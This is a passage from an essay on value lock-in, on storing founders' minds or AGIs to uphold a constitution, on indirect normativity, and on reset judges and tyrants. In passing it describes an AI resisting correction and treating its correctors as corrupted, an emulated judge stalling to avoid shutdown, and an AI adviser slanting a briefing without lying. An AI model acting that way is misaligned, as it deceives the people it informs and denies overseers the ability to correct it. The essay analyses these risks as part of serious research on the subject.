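5. Copies that know less check copies that know more. If a less-informed copy reads a faithful summary of another's reasoning and is sure that it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken, the institution treats this as a warning.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar arrangement in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power trains an AGI to understand and uphold a constitution, gives the AGI the means to enforce it, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. Later AGIs will learn and change as they work, so the original is reloaded from time to time to check that they still uphold the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

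Anyone who emulated the founders would have to decide which founder to ask, and whether to ask the Madison of 1791 or of 1816. In 1791, three years after ratification, Hamilton thought the constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank, but Madison disagreed. As president in 1816, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank.

When a constitutional court interprets a text the founders wrote, later judges may read their own values into it. A stored mind would remove this risk because it would be both the record and its interpreter, but somebody would still have to tell it about the case.

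### What lock-in means, and whether it would be desirable

A society that followed a stored mind indefinitely would be in a state of *lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. For example, a treaty would lock in free elections in a country if it raised the probability of the country still holding them in ten thousand years from 30% to 99%.

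Under this definition, something can be locked in even if it could still change. Elections are locked in, for example, if rulers could abolish them at any time but almost certainly never will. The definition also covers both a rash decision by one person and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this breadth as a drawback. Because of it, knowing that something is locked in isn't enough to tell whether it is bad.

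*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be technically feasible and says little about whether anyone should try it. The paper treats the argument about storage as solid, but expresses less confidence that designers could give AI the intended values and keep those values from drifting. Fixing bad values permanently could be a catastrophe, but the paper suggests it might be good to make some things last, such as basic human rights. It also describes as plausible the view that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

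MacAskill describes what AGI would make possible and argues that events this century are fairly likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He does not recommend an everlasting constitution, and he worries that people able to choose the next generation's values will lock in the moral opinions of their own time. But he thinks some treaties enforced by AGI, which need not be permanent, would benefit both sides by preventing war.

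Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, objected that we shouldn't ask whether locking in values is feasible without also asking how much value it would sacrifice. If the only way to lock in a set of values gave up 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the feasibility. This seems right, and most of the difficulties below concern what would have to be given up to keep a stored mind reliable.

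### Defining a goal by what a person would conclude

An AI might also be able to follow a recorded person's judgment without running a copy of that person. *Indirect normativity* means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives this definition). Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a function that scores possible worlds:

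U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an ideal process of reflection

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make such a definition exact. He presented the result as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

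*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains the proposal. Designers first make a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specify an imaginary setting in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever scoring function the brain finally arrives at. This definition can be exact even if nobody can compute the answer, just as there is an exact number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, though nobody will ever count them. An AI could still make good guesses about the answer. For example, it could be confident that almost anyone who thought for centuries would object to the AI killing everybody, and it could act on that from the first day.

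This arrangement fixes where the reflection starts and lets the recorded person change their mind, but only within the imaginary setting. If the real person, or everyone alive, reached a different view, that would count only as evidence of what the recorded person would conclude.

The blog post's main objection is that the designers' technical choices would also be moral ones. Hungry people reason badly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but knowing what hunger feels like is part of why people care about those who are starving. The designers would have to decide whether the imaginary person gets hungry and how many centuries to let them think, and each decision could change the result. Christiano later had a related worry that people in a hypothetical setting so unlike ours might reach conclusions that are bad, or at least different from our own.

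Dai suggested that an AI learn from *idealised humans*, who would think in better conditions than real people do. They might be emulations living together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, where nobody could manipulate them and they would meet strange new ideas only when they were ready. The AI's final goal would refer to what these people would conclude. Since running them might take far too much computing power, the AI would first learn from real people, as the best available evidence of those conclusions. If real people later became corrupted, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised humans' conclusions directly.

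Dai added that the AI should not wait for real people to contradict one another, because they might all be corrupted in the same direction. This happened in the persuaded country, and few other proposals account for it. But the AI would also have to resist real people's attempts to change its goal. If its designers had described the idealised humans badly, it would resist correction just as firmly and treat the people trying to correct it as corrupted.

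### Who briefs the founder

A copy restored after two hundred years knows only what others tell it about the present. In the persuaded country, the officials preparing its briefing would probably ask an AI adviser to help. Without lying, the adviser could report that loneliness and domestic violence have fallen and that citizens are content. It could also translate the founder's word "privacy" as "concealment", because people now use the word that way. The founder might then approve the repeal, and parliament could tell doubters that the author of the privacy laws agreed with it. People also brief constitutional courts selectively, but judges live in the country and may notice what both sides have left out.

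Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing copies in different ways. If one official slants the evidence, copies who heard a different account will disagree, which will show that something is wrong. Letting copies advise on the briefings also helps, because they may notice a gap that no citizen would. For example, a copy might ask why nobody had mentioned the people who objected.

This works well against one dishonest official but less well when everybody shares the same bias. Ten briefings based on the same statistics and newspapers may leave out the same things, and the copies will then agree. The founder could reduce this danger by storing a list of questions along with her mind, before anyone can influence her. She might refuse to judge any proposal until she knew who would profit from it and had spoken to people who opposed it. She could also require officials to produce original documents.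 But she would need time to read them, and the more she learned about the present, the less she would resemble the person who was archived.

### Judging what one has not lived through

The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, but quickly changed his mind when he agreed to undergo it himself. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since that is why interrogators use it, but being told so had not been enough. One critic of idealised humans used this case to argue that real people in a situation may judge it better than idealised people who only reason about it from a safe distance. A freshly restored founder may likewise judge the changed world less well than the people living in it, because she has lived only in the world before the change. The Parkinson's patient who chose his stimulator, by contrast, had lived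 both with and without it.

Christiano replied that idealised people can choose any experience they think would improve their judgment, even being waterboarded. Dai added that they could wait until they had worked out how to do it safely, while real people often face new experiences before they are ready. The critic accepted this answer.

Letting idealised people have experiences for themselves is a good answer to the claim that they must judge from afar, but it depends on their choosing the right experiences. Hitchens had to accept an offer that most people would decline, and a founder who thinks she already understands something has little reason to try it. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences adds a further difficulty, because a person can't fully know beforehand what such an experience would teach her. Some experiences also take decades. To learn what it is like to grow old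 in a country without privacy, a copy of the founder would have to grow old there, or in a very good simulation of it. By then the institution would be consulting a citizen of the new society who had the founder's memories, rather than a fresh copy of her.

### Preserved values and flawed reasoning

Even a founder whose values never changed could misjudge what those values require. Dai imagines a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter and that we should produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It fills its territory with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI then finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so the civilisation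 replaces its hedonium with the new design, which produces something other than pleasure, even though everyone still values pleasure as much as before.

Restoring the original AI would not help if it had the same flaw, because it would find the argument convincing too. Locking in the old design instead of the goal would stop this mistake, but the old design might be poor. A new argument could also mislead the civilisation about how to get more of the old design.

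The proposed defence is to repeat important reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. An open-minded civilisation with plenty of time is unlikely to remain wrong forever. This is plausible, but it relies on the reviewers being different from one another, and copies of one founder would all share the same weaknesses, such as being too easily persuaded by elegant arguments. Different founders, or AI systems with separate origins, would give better protection, although a society would then need a way to settle disputes between them.

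A very cautious civilisation could forbid most of its AIs to think about ethics or philosophy, which would protect people from bad arguments but also deprive them of good ones. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch every misleading argument, and pointed out that using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions first. The reply was that the civilisation would have to be unreasonably conservative, which seemed like a bad idea.

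### When learning changes the judge

Suppose a society had stored the mind of a fair-minded man from 1850 who thought women should not vote. One copy reads two pages about a proposal to let them vote and rejects it. A second copy spends a year reading women's letters and watching elections in which women take part, and approves it. When the first copy reads a summary of the second's reasons, he is appalled.

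Under Finnveden and colleagues' procedure, his reaction would be a warning that the second copy's values had drifted. A copy who had spent a year talking to the persuaded country's advisers would set off the same warning. The less-informed copy can reliably show that the other has changed, but he can't tell whether the other has learned something or been misled, because he hasn't seen the evidence that changed the other's mind. If he looks at it, he may change too.

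Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the institution's original goal. They suggest three grounds for suspecting drift. A better-informed copy may contradict values that the original stated unambiguously. A less-informed copy may be confident, as the man from 1850 was, that the better-informed copy has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken. Or the verdict may depend on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as which argument they heard first. Only the third is clearly a fault in the reasoning, since the first two could equally well be signs of moral progress.

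An institution that feared drift enough could keep its judges away from any argument that might change them. It could also stop research that might produce such arguments, or even halt technological progress so that no new cases arose. Finnveden and colleagues include these options because they would work, but they hope few institutions would use them.

A less drastic method would be to brief a copy of the founder in stages and record its verdict after each one. If the man from 1850 changed his mind after reading letters from women about their lives, people today could read the same letters and judge whether they were a good reason. If he changed it only after a month with a persuasive companion who presented no new facts, they would have reason to be suspicious. People would still have to use their own judgment, but on a more specific question than whether the founder has become corrupted.

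Resetting him also raises a moral problem. After a year of reading, the second copy may not want to lose what he has learned, and being reset might seem to him like dying. The original man could have agreed to the resets in advance, but this would be a Ulysses contract against a later self who has decision-making capacity and good reasons to refuse. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequently resetting human minds would have severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design AI minds that resetting does not harm. If so, these minds would be more acceptable judges than emulated people, though a less faithful record of any particular founder.

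Emulated people might also favour their own interests over those of the people they are supposed to judge for, as Dai pointed out. A copy who expected officials to switch her off after the verdict would have a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

### Ten copies of one founder

Suppose the founders of a republic ban parents from choosing a child's temperament before birth. They store the mind of Ines, the schoolteacher who drafted the ban, and require her agreement to lift it. A hundred and fifty years later, the procedure is safe. Children who have had it in neighbouring countries are calm and do well at school, and four-fifths of the republic's citizens want to allow it. The republic's court starts ten copies of Ines. Five read the case for lifting the ban and then the case for keeping it, and the other five read the same papers in reverse order. Each copy votes before talking to the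 others.

Six copies vote to lift the ban and four to keep it, and their votes are unrelated to the order of reading. Treating this as a majority for lifting the ban would be a mistake, because if every copy had tossed a coin, the result would have been 6–4 or closer about two times in three. The vote suggests that Ines finds the question difficult, or that small accidents in how she thinks about it can change her answer.

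Suppose instead that each copy sides with whichever case it read first, so the vote is 5–5. Coin tosses would produce this pattern only about once in a thousand trials. The court has learned that reading order decides Ines's vote, and she would surely agree that it shouldn't. The court could ask fresh copies to read both cases twice before voting. If order still decides the result, the court has no usable verdict from Ines.

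The court could also vary what the copies know. Suppose only four learn that most parents abroad choose obedience, and those four vote to keep the ban while the other six vote to lift it. This 6–4 split is much more useful than the earlier one because it probably shows which fact matters to her. The court should check that the fact is true and tell the other six. If they then vote to keep the ban, citizens will know her objection and can decide whether they share it.

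When the copies are allowed to debate, their 6–4 vote might become 9–1, perhaps because one of them had a good argument or because one spoke first and sounded sure. Reset minds have an advantage over a human jury here, because the court can start ten new copies and give them the argument in writing. If the argument persuades them too, its success did not depend on the speaker's manner.

If all ten copies agreed from the start, the court would learn more about Ines but little about whether she was right. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help because it assumes that voters err independently, and ten copies of one schoolteacher may all overvalue a quiet classroom. A vote also wouldn't show whether the citizens had come to want the procedure for good reasons. The court would have to examine how their opinion changed, including whether the clinics that sell the procedure had paid for the campaign.

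The court also needs a rule for a vote that stays split. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. Here that would probably mean keeping the ban, so an undecided founder would overrule four-fifths of the living. It seems better to treat a lasting split as a sign that her values don't settle the question, and to let the citizens decide after a delay. The delay matters because they could still lift the ban later, but could not restore a grown child's original temperament after her parents had replaced it.

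### The same method in the hands of a tyrant

The procedure does not require the founder to be good. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If a copy began to doubt, a freshly restored Stalin could detect the change and have that copy reset.

At present, dictators die and depend on supporters who may desert them. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would add little to a ruler's time in power. The greater danger is that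 a regime could replace its soldiers and officials with AI systems that never desert, and use reset judges to keep them loyal.

A tyrant would not need all this technology at the beginning. MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for rulers who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure it for another twenty, and then for forty. In time, they might be able to design new people who sincerely approve of the regime. Such a country would resemble the persuaded one, except that someone would have intended the result, and it would have little need for secret police because no one would want to rebel. A dictator would also be a poor judge of when to change course, because dictators never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

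The risk that somebody else will lock in their values first gives every group a reason to entrench its own, so it can't be used to decide which group should. MacAskill notes that supporters of democracy may be tempted to lock in their values because it can seem reckless to leave a society open to a future fascist takeover. A fascist could make the same argument about liberal democracy.

It matters more what the stored mind controls and whether anyone can dismiss it. A democracy might give a reset judge one narrow task, such as deciding whether an election was free, and let voters replace the judge by a large majority at two successive elections. This would fit Finnveden and colleagues' suggestion of an institution that resists all change except from endorsed sources. A tyrant would give no one the power to dismiss the judge. Voters in the persuaded country would have that power, however,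 and might sincerely dismiss the only judge who still remembered why people once closed their doors.
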